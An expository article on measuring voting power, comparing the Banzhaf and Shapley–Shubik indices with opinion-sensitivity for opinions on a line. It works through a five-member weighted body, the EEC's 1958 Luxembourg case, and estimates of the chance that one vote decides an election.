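# Voting power indices and opinion-sensitivity: two ways to measure a voter's influence when opinions lie on a line

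## Opinions on a line and the rules that turn them into an outcome

Voting power is a voter's ability to influence a collective decision. It can differ considerably from the number of votes the voter holds, and statisticians, lawyers, economists and game theorists have proposed ways to measure it since the 1940s. The two most widely used measures are the Banzhaf index, which is the chance that a voter's yes or no decides the result when all the others vote at random, and the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the share of all orderings of the voters in which a given voter completes the majority. Both are *a priori* measures, meaning they depend on the voting rules alone and not on what the voters want.

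More recently, some researchers have treated each voter's opinion as a point on a scale and measured the voter's influence by how far the collective outcome moves when that opinion moves and the others stay fixed. The change in outcome per unit of change in the opinion is the voter's opinion-sensitivity. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2018) call it *representation* in *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections*. To compare it with the two indices, we need to define exactly what an opinion is and which rules turn several opinions into one outcome.

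### Opinions, proposals and cut-points

Suppose a town council must decide how much to spend on a park, from 0 to 10 million. Each councillor has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the farther they are from it. That favourite amount is the councillor's opinion, which much of the literature calls an *ideal point*. Preferences that decline on both sides of a single ideal point are called *single-peaked*. The scale need not measure money. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use one point on a left–right spectrum to represent all of a citizen's political beliefs. This is a drastic simplification, but according to *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013), which extends the classical indices to continuous scales, a single line often approximates many-sided opinions well.

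The council can vote yes or no on one proposal, or it can pick a point on the scale.

Suppose the town now spends 2 million and somebody proposes 8 million. A councillor who prefers whichever amount is closer to their opinion votes yes if that opinion is above 5, the midpoint between 2 and 8, and no if it is below. The midpoint is the *cut-point* of the proposal. With a status quo *s* and a proposal *p*, the cut-point is (*s* + *p*)/2. Both the individual votes and the outcome are only yes or no. A councillor's vote depends only on which side of the cut-point their opinion falls, so opinions of 5.1 and 10 both produce a yes.

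A list of the sets of voters whose joint yes is enough to pass a proposal completely describes a yes/no rule. Game theorists call each such set a *winning coalition*. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the word "coalition" because it suggests an alliance, while the members need only have voted the same way. They hold that under any sensible rule, a unanimous yes passes the proposal, a unanimous no blocks it, and a proposal that passes still passes if one more voter switches from no to yes. This scheme, like most of the literature on voting power, does not allow for abstention.

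The most common way to write such a rule is with voting weights. Each voter has a *weight*, which is a number of votes, and the proposal passes if the weights of the yes-voters add up to at least a fixed *quota*. The usual shorthand lists the quota and then the weights: [*q*; *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ].

Weights are a poor guide to influence, as two rules in *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* illustrate. Under both [5; 4, 3, 2] and [2; 1, 1, 1], any two voters can pass a proposal and no voter can do so alone. The voter with four votes under the first rule therefore has no more say over yes/no results than the voter with two.

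The running example is a body of five members. A has three votes, B, C, D and E have one each, and a proposal needs 4 of the 7 votes, written [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]. A needs only one partner to pass a proposal, whereas the other four can pass one without A only if they all agree. Of the 32 possible sets of yes-voters, 16 win: the 15 that contain A and at least one other member, and the set of B, C, D and E. Exactly half of the sets win because, however the members divide, one side has at least 4 votes and the other has at most 3.

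### Median, weighted median and average

When the body picks a point on the scale, it needs a rule that assigns one number to every possible set of opinions. Let the five members hold these opinions about the park:

| Member | Votes | Opinion (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 7 |
| E | 1 | 9 |

The *median* is the middle opinion when each person counts once, here C's 6. (With an even number of voters, the usual convention takes the midpoint between the two middle opinions.)

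The *weighted median* is the opinion at which a count of votes, rather than voters, from one end of the scale first passes half of the total. With 7 votes, the count must pass 3.5. From the low end, A has 3 votes and B brings the count to 4, so the weighted median is B's opinion, which is also 4. The count from the high end gives the same answer, since E, D and C together have only 3 votes and B again brings the count to 4. The two counts can disagree only when some group at one end of the scale holds exactly half of the votes, which cannot happen with seven votes.

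The *weighted average* multiplies each opinion *x* by its holder's weight *w*, adds up, and divides by the total weight:

outcome = (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) = (3·3 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 9) / 7 = 35/7 = 5.

The same five opinions lead to 6, 4 or 5 million, depending on the rule. Under the weighted median, A's extra votes pull the result down from 6 to 4 million, but that result is the opinion of B, who has one vote and stands between A and everyone else.

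The weighted median minimizes the total distance to the opinions, counting each distance once per vote. That total is 13 at 4 million and 14 at 5 million. The weighted average minimizes the total *squared* distance, counted the same way, which is 41 at 4 million and 34 at 5 million. Squaring makes distant opinions count for more, so E, far out at 9 million, pulls the average more strongly than the median.

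### Why majority voting leads to the median

A weighted median connects the two forms of decision because no other point can beat it in a yes/no vote. In a vote between 4 million and 6 million, the cut-point is 5, so C, D and E prefer 6, but their 3 votes lose to the 4 votes of A and B. In a vote between 4 million and 3 million, the cut-point is 3.5, so only A prefers 3, and A's 3 votes lose to the other 4.

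This reasoning applies generally. Everyone at or below the weighted median prefers it to any higher point, and these voters hold more than half of the votes. Everyone at or above it prefers it to any lower point, and they too hold more than half. Social choice theorists call a point that wins every such pairwise contest a *Condorcet winner*, and for this reason Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, take the weighted median as the decision of an assembly under simple majority rule. The weighted average can lose such a contest. The average of 5 million loses to 4 million, because A and B both lie below the cut-point of 4.5 million and have 4 votes between them. The average is a more natural outcome when the procedure itself averages, as when a competition adds up the judges' marks.

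In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black published the version with one vote per person, now called the *median voter theorem*. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, lists its assumptions: members have single-peaked preferences, anyone may propose any alternative at any time, and every vote is between two alternatives. Someone will then propose the median opinion, if only the member who holds it, and no other alternative can defeat it.

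The theorem does not extend to elections in which candidates differ on more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. They give conditions under which the average opinion is unbeatable instead, but only if a challenger needs a 64% majority to win.

Anthony Downs extended the argument from committees to elections in his 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. Two candidates compete, and every citizen votes for the nearer one. If one candidate stands at the median and the other to the right, the median citizen and everyone to the left of the median vote for the first, who therefore gets more than half of the votes. The same reasoning applies if the rival is on the left. Neither candidate can do better than the median, so both adopt it, and the winner's position is the median opinion.

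This conclusion depends on the assumptions about voters. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model, each citizen favours the nearer candidate with a probability that grows with the difference between the citizen's squared distances to the two candidates. Competition for these voters leads both candidates to the average opinion, not the median. According to *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces*, the median model describes real elections rather badly. This objection is weaker for a committee that chooses a point directly, because no candidate has to guess where the median lies.

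### Votes and opinions, influence and agreement

A voter's opinion can change without changing their vote, and this is where the measures of influence differ. On the proposal to raise spending from 2 to 8 million, with its cut-point at 5, C, D and E vote yes, which makes 3 votes, and the proposal fails. If B's opinion rises from 4 to 4.9, B still votes no and the proposal still fails. If it rises to 5.1, B votes yes and the proposal passes. E's opinion could fall from 9 to 5.5 without changing E's vote. If the council had instead used the weighted median to pick a point, B's move from 4 to 4.9 would have moved the outcome from 4 to 4.9 as well.

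Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, distinguish the two measures by asking whether the outcome would change if a voter acted differently, and whether it would change if the voter wanted something different and acted on it. The classical indices vary the vote, while opinion-sensitivity varies the opinion and applies the rule to find the resulting change in the outcome, if any.

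Influence also differs from agreement with the result. Napel and Widgrén imagine a group of boys voting on their leader's proposals for the afternoon. The leader's little brother has no vote, but he tends to like what his brother likes. The group's choice is therefore closer on average to his wishes than to those of the boys who vote, which makes him successful but not powerful. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam reject distance from the outcome as a definition of representation for the same reason. They do not count an opinion as represented if it has no causal effect on the result, even when the result matches it.

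### Who proposed what

People worried about voting power before there was mathematics to measure it. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this concern to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would dominate the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc.

Lionel Penrose, who worked mainly in genetics and psychiatry, published the first scientific treatment of voting power in 1946. With the new United Nations in mind, he measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and he observed that this excess is half the voter's chance of being decisive. In 1952 he doubled the measure, which made it identical to what people now call the Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover report that mainstream work on voting power hardly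 mentioned him until the late 1990s.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, unaware of Penrose's work, introduced their index in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They adapted it from Shapley's 1953 formula for the value of a cooperative game to each player, and applied it to the United States Congress and other bodies.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf came to the subject through the Supreme Court's "one person, one vote" rulings of the 1960s. In 1965 he proposed comparing legislators by counting the combinations of votes in which each could change the result by switching sides. He had unknowingly reinvented Penrose's idea. The social scientists Douglas Rae and James Coleman reinvented it again, in 1969 and 1971 respectively.

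All this work concerned yes/no votes. By the late 1990s, the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis were objecting that the indices leave out preferences, procedures and strategy. Napel and Widgrén replied in 2004 with a framework that defines power as the sensitivity of the outcome to a player's action or preference, and they recovered the older indices as special cases. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam applied the idea to mass elections in a paper first circulated in 2018 and published in 2020. They assume nothing about how citizens vote and require only that if every opinion shifts by the same amount, the outcome shifts by that amount too.

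## The Banzhaf index: the chance of casting the deciding vote

A voter has a *swing* when, given the other votes, the proposal passes if this voter says yes and fails if this voter says no. In the council's vote on raising park spending from 2 to 8 million, C, D and E say yes and have 3 of the 4 votes they need. A and B each have a swing, because a yes from either would pass the proposal. C has none, because the proposal fails whether C says yes (3 votes) or no (2 votes).

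The Banzhaf index of a voter is the probability of having a swing when each of the others votes yes or no with probability one half, independently of the rest. With *n* voters, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different combinations, and under this assumption all of them are equally likely. The probability is therefore a matter of counting:

Banzhaf index of voter *i* = (number of combinations of the other votes that give *i* a swing) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

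Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *Power indices and minimal winning coalitions*, call the numerator the *Banzhaf score*. Many authors divide each voter's score by the sum of all the scores to get the *normalised* Banzhaf index, whose values add up to 1. Some authors use "index" only for the normalised version and call the probability a "measure".

Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that the coin flips express a lack of information about how anyone will vote. They are not a theory of how people make up their minds. For opinions on a line, this means that each voter's opinion is as likely to lie on the yes side of the cut-point as on the no side, and that knowing one voter's side doesn't help predict another's.

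The index also measures only the effect a vote causes. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that it compares a yes with a no while all the other votes stay the same. If neighbours tend to vote alike, one neighbour's yes is evidence that the others will vote yes too, but that evidence adds nothing to that voter's power. Opinion-sensitivity also measures only a causal effect, but it holds the other opinions fixed instead of the other votes.

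Penrose justified the measure using probability rather than game theory. In his 1965 *Rutgers Law Review* article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", Banzhaf argued that legislators' power is not proportional to the votes they hold. According to Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, serious attempts to measure influence over a yes/no result repeatedly lead to this index or a generalisation of it. The political theorist Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick" in 1980, then proposed a measure of "decisiveness" that is identical to Penrose's.

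### The five-member body

In the body [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the four members other than A can vote in 16 combinations. A's vote decides the result in all but two of them. If all four say no, the proposal fails even with A's three votes, and if all four say yes, it passes without them. A therefore has a swing in 14 of the 16 combinations, or 7/8.

B has a swing only if the others cast exactly 3 yes votes. This happens when only A votes yes, or when C, D and E vote yes and A votes no. That makes 2 combinations out of 16, or 1/8, and the same holds for C, D and E.

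| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Swings (of 16) | Banzhaf index | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 43% | 14 | 7/8 | 7/11 (64%) |
| B, C, D, E (each) | 1 | 14% | 2 | 1/8 | 1/11 (9%) |

A has three times as many votes as B and seven times as many swings.

### Luxembourg, 1958

The best-known example comes from the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 until the first enlargement in 1973, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. Under the qualified-majority rule, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

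Luxembourg could have a swing only if the other five members cast exactly 11 yes votes. Their weights were all even, so their yes votes could never total 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

Kirsch and Langner find that, out of 32 combinations, each of the three large countries casts the deciding vote in 10, Belgium and the Netherlands in 6 each, and Luxembourg in none. The index is therefore 5/16 for France and 3/16 for Belgium. In normalised form, France has 5/21, or 24%, almost exactly its share of the votes (4/17), and Belgium has 1/7, slightly more than its share.

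In *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) write that Steven Brams and Paul Affuso probably gave the first academic demonstration of Luxembourg's position, in 1976. Brams and Affuso also found that a new member can increase an old member's power even though the old member's share of the votes shrinks, because new weights make new vote totals possible. Luxembourg gained power with each enlargement. Kovács and colleagues applied the index to the present Council, where a proposal needs 55% of the member states representing 65% of the population, and found that the smallest countries would gain power if the Western Balkan states joined.

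Surprises like Luxembourg's occur mostly in small voting bodies. In the American Electoral College, where states held from 3 to 54 of the 538 votes, Gelman and colleagues found that each state's Banzhaf index is proportional to its electoral votes, with a relative error below 10%.

### Many equal voters

Suppose *n* voters have one vote each, *n* is odd, and a simple majority decides. A voter then has a swing exactly when the other *n* − 1 split evenly. The index is the number of ways to choose half of those *n* − 1 voters, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. It is 1/2 for three voters, 3/8 for five, and 70/256 (about 0.273) for nine.

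For large *n* there is a simple approximation. The number of yes votes among *n* − 1 coin flips has a standard deviation of √(*n* − 1)/2, and its distribution is close to a normal curve. The height of a normal curve at its centre is 1 divided by √(2π) times the standard deviation. Substituting the standard deviation gives √(2/(π(*n* − 1))), which for large *n* is practically

Banzhaf index ≈ √(2/(π*n*)).

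The formula gives 0.266 for nine voters, already close to the exact value. By the same formula, each voter in an electorate a hundred times as large has a tenth of the power, not a hundredth.

The index summed over all *n* voters is about √(2*n*/π). The total is 2.5 for nine voters and about 800 for a million. It can exceed 1 because many voters can have a swing in the same vote. If nine voters split 5 to 4, each of the five on the winning side could reverse the result by switching. The total is the average number of voters who have a swing. For the five-member body, it is 7/8 + 4/8 = 11/8.

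This total depends on the rule. Gelman imagines a committee of nine that draws one member by lot and lets that member decide. Each member's chance of deciding is then 1/9, or 0.111, compared with 0.273 under majority voting. The normalised index is 1/9 under both rules, so it does not reflect that every member has less power under the lottery.

Garrett and Tsebelis, two critics of the indices, ran into this problem. They cited normalised values for four Mediterranean governments in the EU's Council of Ministers, which added up to about 0.32 when the four voted separately and fell to 0.247 when they voted as a bloc. They asked why governments would form a bloc that loses them power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the bloc would have a swing with probability 0.355, while the four separate probabilities add up to only 0.325. The bloc's normalised share fell because the other countries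 gained influence too. However, Felsenthal and Machover warn against reading the sum of the separate probabilities as the group's joint influence, since several members can have a swing in the same vote.

### A million voters

For a million voters, the index is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50, still independently, the probability of an even split is multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9996⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The chance of a swing therefore falls from 0.0008 to about 10⁻⁹⁰.

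Such a small shift in the voters' leanings cannot plausibly make that much difference to anyone's influence. The problem is that the calculation treats the probability as exactly known. If a million people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of voting yes, the yes share has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. An even result would be 20 standard deviations away, so the winner is practically certain under this assumption. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, objects that the usual method assumes voters know in advance how many people will vote for each candidate, and credits I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer with the correct formulation in 1975.

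The even-odds model has the same defect. It implies that, with a million votes, the margin between the two sides has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Margins in large elections are usually much wider.

Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, are among those who derived the alternative by letting the probability of a yes vote vary. In a large electorate, the width of the yes share's probability distribution then depends on how uncertain the election is and hardly at all on the number of voters. With *n* voters, neighbouring values of the share lie 1/*n* apart, so the chance of an even split is roughly the height of the distribution at 50%, divided by *n*. The chance of a swing is therefore proportional to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

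If a forecast puts the yes share at 51%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the height of the normal curve at 50% is 12.6. With a million voters, each voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is then about 1 in 80,000.

| What is known about the other million voters | Chance of a swing |
|---|---|
| Each votes yes with probability exactly 0.50 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Each votes yes with probability exactly 0.51 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ |
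| The yes share is forecast at 51%, give or take 3 points | 1 in 80,000 |

The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), has shown that figures like 10⁻⁹⁰ can be ruled out without a precise forecast. He assumes only that the distribution of the vote share has a single peak, and he uses only the number of voters, *n*, and the underdog's chance of winning. The curve must fall steadily from 50% outwards on at least one side, so its height at 50% is at least the average height on that side. That average is twice the chance that the result falls on that side, which is at least the underdog's chance of winning. The chance of a swing is therefore at least 2/*n* times the underdog's chance of winning. If the underdog has a 10% chance among a million voters, the chance of a swing is at least 1 in 5 million.

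Recounts and lawsuits, like those in Florida in 2000, hardly change the chance that one vote affects the outcome of a large election, as Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) show in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. No single vote decides a disputed count, but each extra vote raises the candidate's chance of winning by a small amount over a wide range of close results. These small amounts add up to the same probability as casting the single deciding vote in a perfect count.

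### Testing the square root against elections

The two formulas predict different margins in real elections. If votes are coin flips, percentage margins should shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a state with a hundred times as many voters should have margins a tenth as wide. If the 1/*n* rule is right, percentage margins should not depend on the number of voters.

Gelman and colleagues (2004) tested this on the margins in every state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to *n* raised to some power. The power would be −0.5 if voters flipped coins and 0 if margins didn't depend on a state's size. The best fit was −0.16, with a standard error of 0.03, so a state with a hundred times as many voters as another would have margins about half as wide.

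They then repeated the analysis on elections to the lower and upper houses of American state legislatures, the US House of Representatives and the US Senate, and on national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. They left out races in which the loser received less than 10% of the vote. In all five groups the fitted power was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Together, the results suggest a power of about −0.1 for margins, which makes the chance of a swing proportional to about *n*⁻⁰·⁹.

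US House elections are close far less often than they would be if people voted by coin flip. Among about 20,000 contested House elections over a century, Gelman and colleagues counted no ties and about 500 (2.5%) with a margin under 1,000 votes. If 200,000 people had voted by coin flip in each election, about 97% of the margins would have been under 1,000 votes, and about 36 elections would have ended in a tie.

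The explanation is that voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts a whole country or region towards one party. To test this explanation, the 2004 paper removes the shared movements from the data. For each presidential election, it takes the votes by congressional district, shifts them so that the national result is even, and groups the districts at random into artificial states. The fitted power then becomes −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if voters decided by coin flip. The square-root rule would hold if there were no national, regional or state-wide swings in opinion.

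Some kinds of agreement among voters leave the square-root rule intact. The 2002 paper models voters as the tips of a branching tree, with regions, districts and neighbourhoods as the branches. A leaning towards yes or no starts at the top, and each branch copies the one above it, except that with probability *r* it takes the opposite leaning. If every branch splits in two and *r* is above about 0.15, agreement dies out quickly enough for margins to shrink at the square-root rate. Below that value they shrink more slowly, and *r* = 0.05 reproduces the observed −0.16. The paper does not present the tree as a realistic picture of an electorate, but the model shows that a little agreement among neighbours would not break the rule, while leanings that survive through many levels would.

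### Estimates for presidential elections

In a US presidential election, a vote decides the result only if the voter's state is tied and the state's electoral votes settle the national outcome. Researchers estimate both chances from forecasts. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, showed how to do this even though no single vote has ever decided a presidential election. For the elections from 1952 to 1992, their method gave very low chances in every state, with little difference between large and small states. Voters in the smallest states had a slightly higher chance because every state has at least three electoral votes.

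In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) calculated a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, as of a week before the 2008 US presidential election. The average voter's chance was 1 in 60 million. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

The figures for 2016 were higher. Gelman (2016) reported 1 in a million for New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million for Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and practically nothing for states such as Maryland and Wyoming. The New Hampshire figure is the product of two probabilities in a table published by pakremp, who did the calculation. The state's electoral votes had a 4% chance of being critical, and if they were, the chance of a tie in the state was 1 in 40,000. If New Hampshire's roughly 700,000 voters had voted by coin flip, the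 chance of a tie would have been about 1 in 1,000.

For 2024, one estimate based on a published forecast gave a voter in Pennsylvania about a 1 in 3 million chance of casting the deciding vote. Another, based on a separate forecast of the vote totals, gave about 1 in 900,000. Even for the same state and year, the estimate depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. Usher (2011), in *An Alternative Explanation of the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, describes a "huge discrepancy" between estimates drawn from past elections and those drawn from theories of how voters behave. The forecast-based estimates still imply that modeling votes as coin flips greatly overstates a voter's power in a large electorate.

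### A measure of rules

Felsenthal and Machover use the index to describe the decision rule as an "empty shell", without regard to the people who will vote under it, and do not claim that it predicts how often anyone will decide a vote. In their view, a constitution should not suit the preferences of the moment, because governments, alliances and issues change. Britain and Spain, for example, may be at opposite ends on fishing and close together on something else. The index also gives the baseline needed to measure how much the current pattern of opinions adds to or takes away from the power the rule gives a voter.

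The economist Dennis Leech adds an argument from rights for counting each combination of votes once. Every member is free to vote either way, so every combination is a legitimate use of that freedom.

Gelman and colleagues accept that voting weights should not follow passing preferences. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for being politically lopsided. But they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all *combinations* of votes as equally likely. A model can treat every voter alike and still let their votes move together, and such models give a chance of a swing proportional to 1/√*n*, to 1/*n* or to something in between. The square root therefore comes from the assumption of independence, not from the voting rule. Since votes moved together in every electoral system they examined, they see no reason for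 an a priori measure to assume independence.

This objection is convincing for large electorates. Felsenthal and Machover's point that preferences change is a good reason to ignore which way Utah leans, but shared swings of opinion persist from election to election. The choice to ignore these swings matters most when constituencies of different sizes elect representatives, because the recommended weights then depend on the square root.

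The choice of model matters less for small bodies. If each member of the five-member body leans 51 to 49 towards yes, A's chance of a swing changes only from 0.875 to 0.8747. A strong lean still matters. If each member says yes with probability 0.9, A's chance is 0.34 and each small member's is 0.07, so A has a little under five times the power of a small member instead of seven times. The Banzhaf index is a voter's chance of a swing when every other member says yes with probability one half. Luxembourg's chance is zero whatever the probability of a yes, because no combination of the other votes gave it a swing.

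Some experimental evidence supports the indices in small groups. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* describes an experiment in which people who controlled blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power that the blocks turned out to have, while other indices and the share of votes did not. But the experiment tested bargaining, in which members trade votes, whereas the Banzhaf index assumes that everyone votes on the merits of the proposal without making deals.

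If the index describes only the voting rules, its value of 0.0008 for a million voters is not the chance that a real person will decide a real election. Measuring a voter's actual influence also requires information about what the voters want. Felsenthal and Machover accept this. They call the study of actual voting power "highly important and useful", but they wrote in 2000 that nobody had yet found a practical way to measure it.

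## The Shapley–Shubik index: who completes the majority in a random order

The Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of the members as equally likely, whereas the Banzhaf index treats every combination of the other members' votes as equally likely. Suppose the members of a body declare their support for a proposal one at a time, until all of them support it. The member whose votes bring the supporters' total up to the quota is the *pivotal voter* of that order. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

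In the five-member body [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], the order A, B, C, D, E gives a running total of 3 votes after A and 4 after B, so B is pivotal. In the order C, D, A, B, E, the total jumps from 2 to 5 when A joins, so A is pivotal. Every order has exactly one pivotal voter, because the total starts at 0, never falls and ends with all the votes. The members' values therefore always add up to 1.

A is equally likely to take any of the five positions in the order. If A comes first, A's three votes are not enough to pass the proposal. If A comes last, the other four members have already passed it. A is pivotal in the three middle positions, so A's index is 3/5. The other four members share the remaining 2/5 equally, which gives them 1/10 each.

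For a general formula, take a set of *s* voters who come before voter *i*. They can line up in *s*! ways, and the *n* − *s* − 1 voters who come after *i* can line up in (*n* − *s* − 1)! ways, out of *n*! orders in all. Voter *i* is pivotal if the set loses without *i* and wins with *i*, which is the same condition as for a swing. So

The Shapley–Shubik index of voter *i* is the probability that *i* completes the majority when all *n* voters are put in a random order, with every order equally likely. It equals the sum of *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! over all sets of other voters that give *i* a swing, meaning sets that fall short of a majority without *i* and reach one with *i*. Here *s* is the number of voters in the set, and each term is the probability that exactly those voters come before *i*.

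B has two swings, one with A alone and one with C, D and E. Each contributes 1!·3!/5! = 1/20, which again makes 1/10.

| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 7/8 | 64% | 60% |
| B, C, D, E (each) | 14% | 1/8 | 9% | 10% |

The two indices count the same swings but weight them differently. If the other four members flip coins, the number of yes votes among them is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. In a random order, the number of members who come before A is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A has no swing when the number is 0 or 4, which has probability 2/16 with coin flips and 2/5 with random orders. The sociologist James Coleman objected to the random-order weighting in 1971. According to Leech (2002), *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*,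 Coleman saw little reason to give the most weight to very small and very large sets when the question is whether one member can turn a loss into a win.

The weights have a natural meaning in terms of yes/no votes. Suppose all members say yes independently with the same probability *p*, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A's chance of a swing is 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴, which is 7/8 when *p* is one half. Its average over all values of *p* is 1 − 1/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, the Shapley–Shubik index. When opinions lie on a line, each value of *p* corresponds to a different cut-point, so the index can be read as an average over cut-points.

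Each of *n* equal voters has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/*n*, compared with a Banzhaf index of √(2/(π*n*)). The Shapley–Shubik index is lower because voters who share an unknown probability *p* of voting yes tend to vote alike, which makes close results rarer. In an electorate of a million, each voter's Shapley–Shubik index is 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,250 if voters flip coins and 1 in 80,000 under the forecast of a close election.

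### Four axioms

Shapley derived his value for cooperative games from a short list of axioms, one of which concerns the sum of two games. The sum of two voting rules is generally not a voting rule, because a set of voters that wins under both would count as 2, and a set can only win (1) or lose (0). In *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975), Pradeep Dubey replaced that axiom with a variant suited to voting rules, now known as transfer. Only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the following four conditions.

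- Null voter: a voter who never has a swing gets 0, like Luxembourg in 1958.
- Symmetry: only a voter's position under the rule matters, so if B and C trade names, they also trade values.
- Sum to 1: the values of all voters add up to 1, as 3/5 + 4/10 does in the five-member body.
- Transfer: if two rules change by gaining the same winning sets, each voter's value changes by the same amount under both.

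An example with three voters, A, B and C, illustrates the transfer axiom. Under a rule that requires all three to agree, each has 1/3. If A and B can now also pass a proposal without C, their values rise to 1/2 each and C's falls to 0. Suppose instead that the original rule requires A and C to agree and B does not matter, so the values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. If A and B can now also pass a proposal without C, the values become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In both cases A and B gain 1/6 each and C loses 1/3. Malawski objects that the axiom is mathematically convenient but has no natural interpretation. Einy and Haimanko (2011), in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, interpret it to mean that the change in a voter's power depends only on the change in the rule.

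The Banzhaf index satisfies null voter, symmetry and transfer, but its values need not add up to 1. In the five-member body they add up to 11/8. Dividing each value by the total makes them add up to 1, but the index then no longer satisfies transfer. In the three-voter example, the normalised index gives A a gain of 1/6 from the first change of rule and only 1/10 from the second.

Requiring the values to sum to 1 affects more than their scale. Three equal voters each have a Banzhaf index of 1/4 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule, so all three gain when the body gives up unanimity. Their Shapley–Shubik values are 1/3 under both rules. Einy and Haimanko show that the sum-to-1 axiom can be weakened to a condition that nobody gains power unless somebody else loses some. Together with the other three axioms, this condition still leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index and its multiples.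 Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), characterise the two indices with lists of axioms that differ in only one axiom. For Shapley–Shubik, that axiom requires that if a set of voters stops being a winning coalition, the total power its members lose equals the total power the others gain. The choice between the indices therefore depends on whether power is a fixed total that voters divide among themselves.

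### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover answer that there are two kinds of voting power. *I-power* is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. *P-power* is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. They argue that the Banzhaf index measures I-power and that the Shapley–Shubik index is an attempt to measure P-power.

The council's vote on the park is a case of I-power, because the park benefits or burdens everybody, however they voted, and each councillor votes on the merits. P-power matters when parties bargain over the ministries in a coalition government, since parties outside the coalition get none. If the five members divided 10 million among the members of a winning coalition, the Shapley–Shubik index would suggest that A could expect 6 million and each of the others 1 million.

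If they are right, researchers should ask what voters get from winning, instead of presenting both indices and leaving the choice to the reader, as Leech says they often do. P-power would make no sense under a secret ballot, because nobody could check who had earned a share. It would also be only relative, so a value of 1/3 for each of three voters under both unanimity and majority rule would not mean that they had the same influence under both rules. An expected loss of P-power would be a good reason not to form a bloc, unlike the fall in the normalised Banzhaf index that Garrett and Tsebelis pointed to.

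Felsenthal and Machover base their case for the index on Shapley's axioms rather than on the random orders, which they note Shapley and Shubik called "just a convenient conceptual device". Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, lists further difficulties with the random orders: members may vote secretly or all at once, some may never agree to vote yes, and members who can see the voting have a reason to choose their place in the order strategically. Felsenthal and Machover add that no index of P-power is fully satisfactory, because nobody has conclusively solved the problem of bargaining among many people.

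Haimanko nevertheless tries to justify the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence without assuming that the values sum to 1. His main condition concerns what happens when one member stops voting and the quota stays the same. If no member can block every proposal alone, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index equals the average of the values the voter would have if each member in turn stopped voting.

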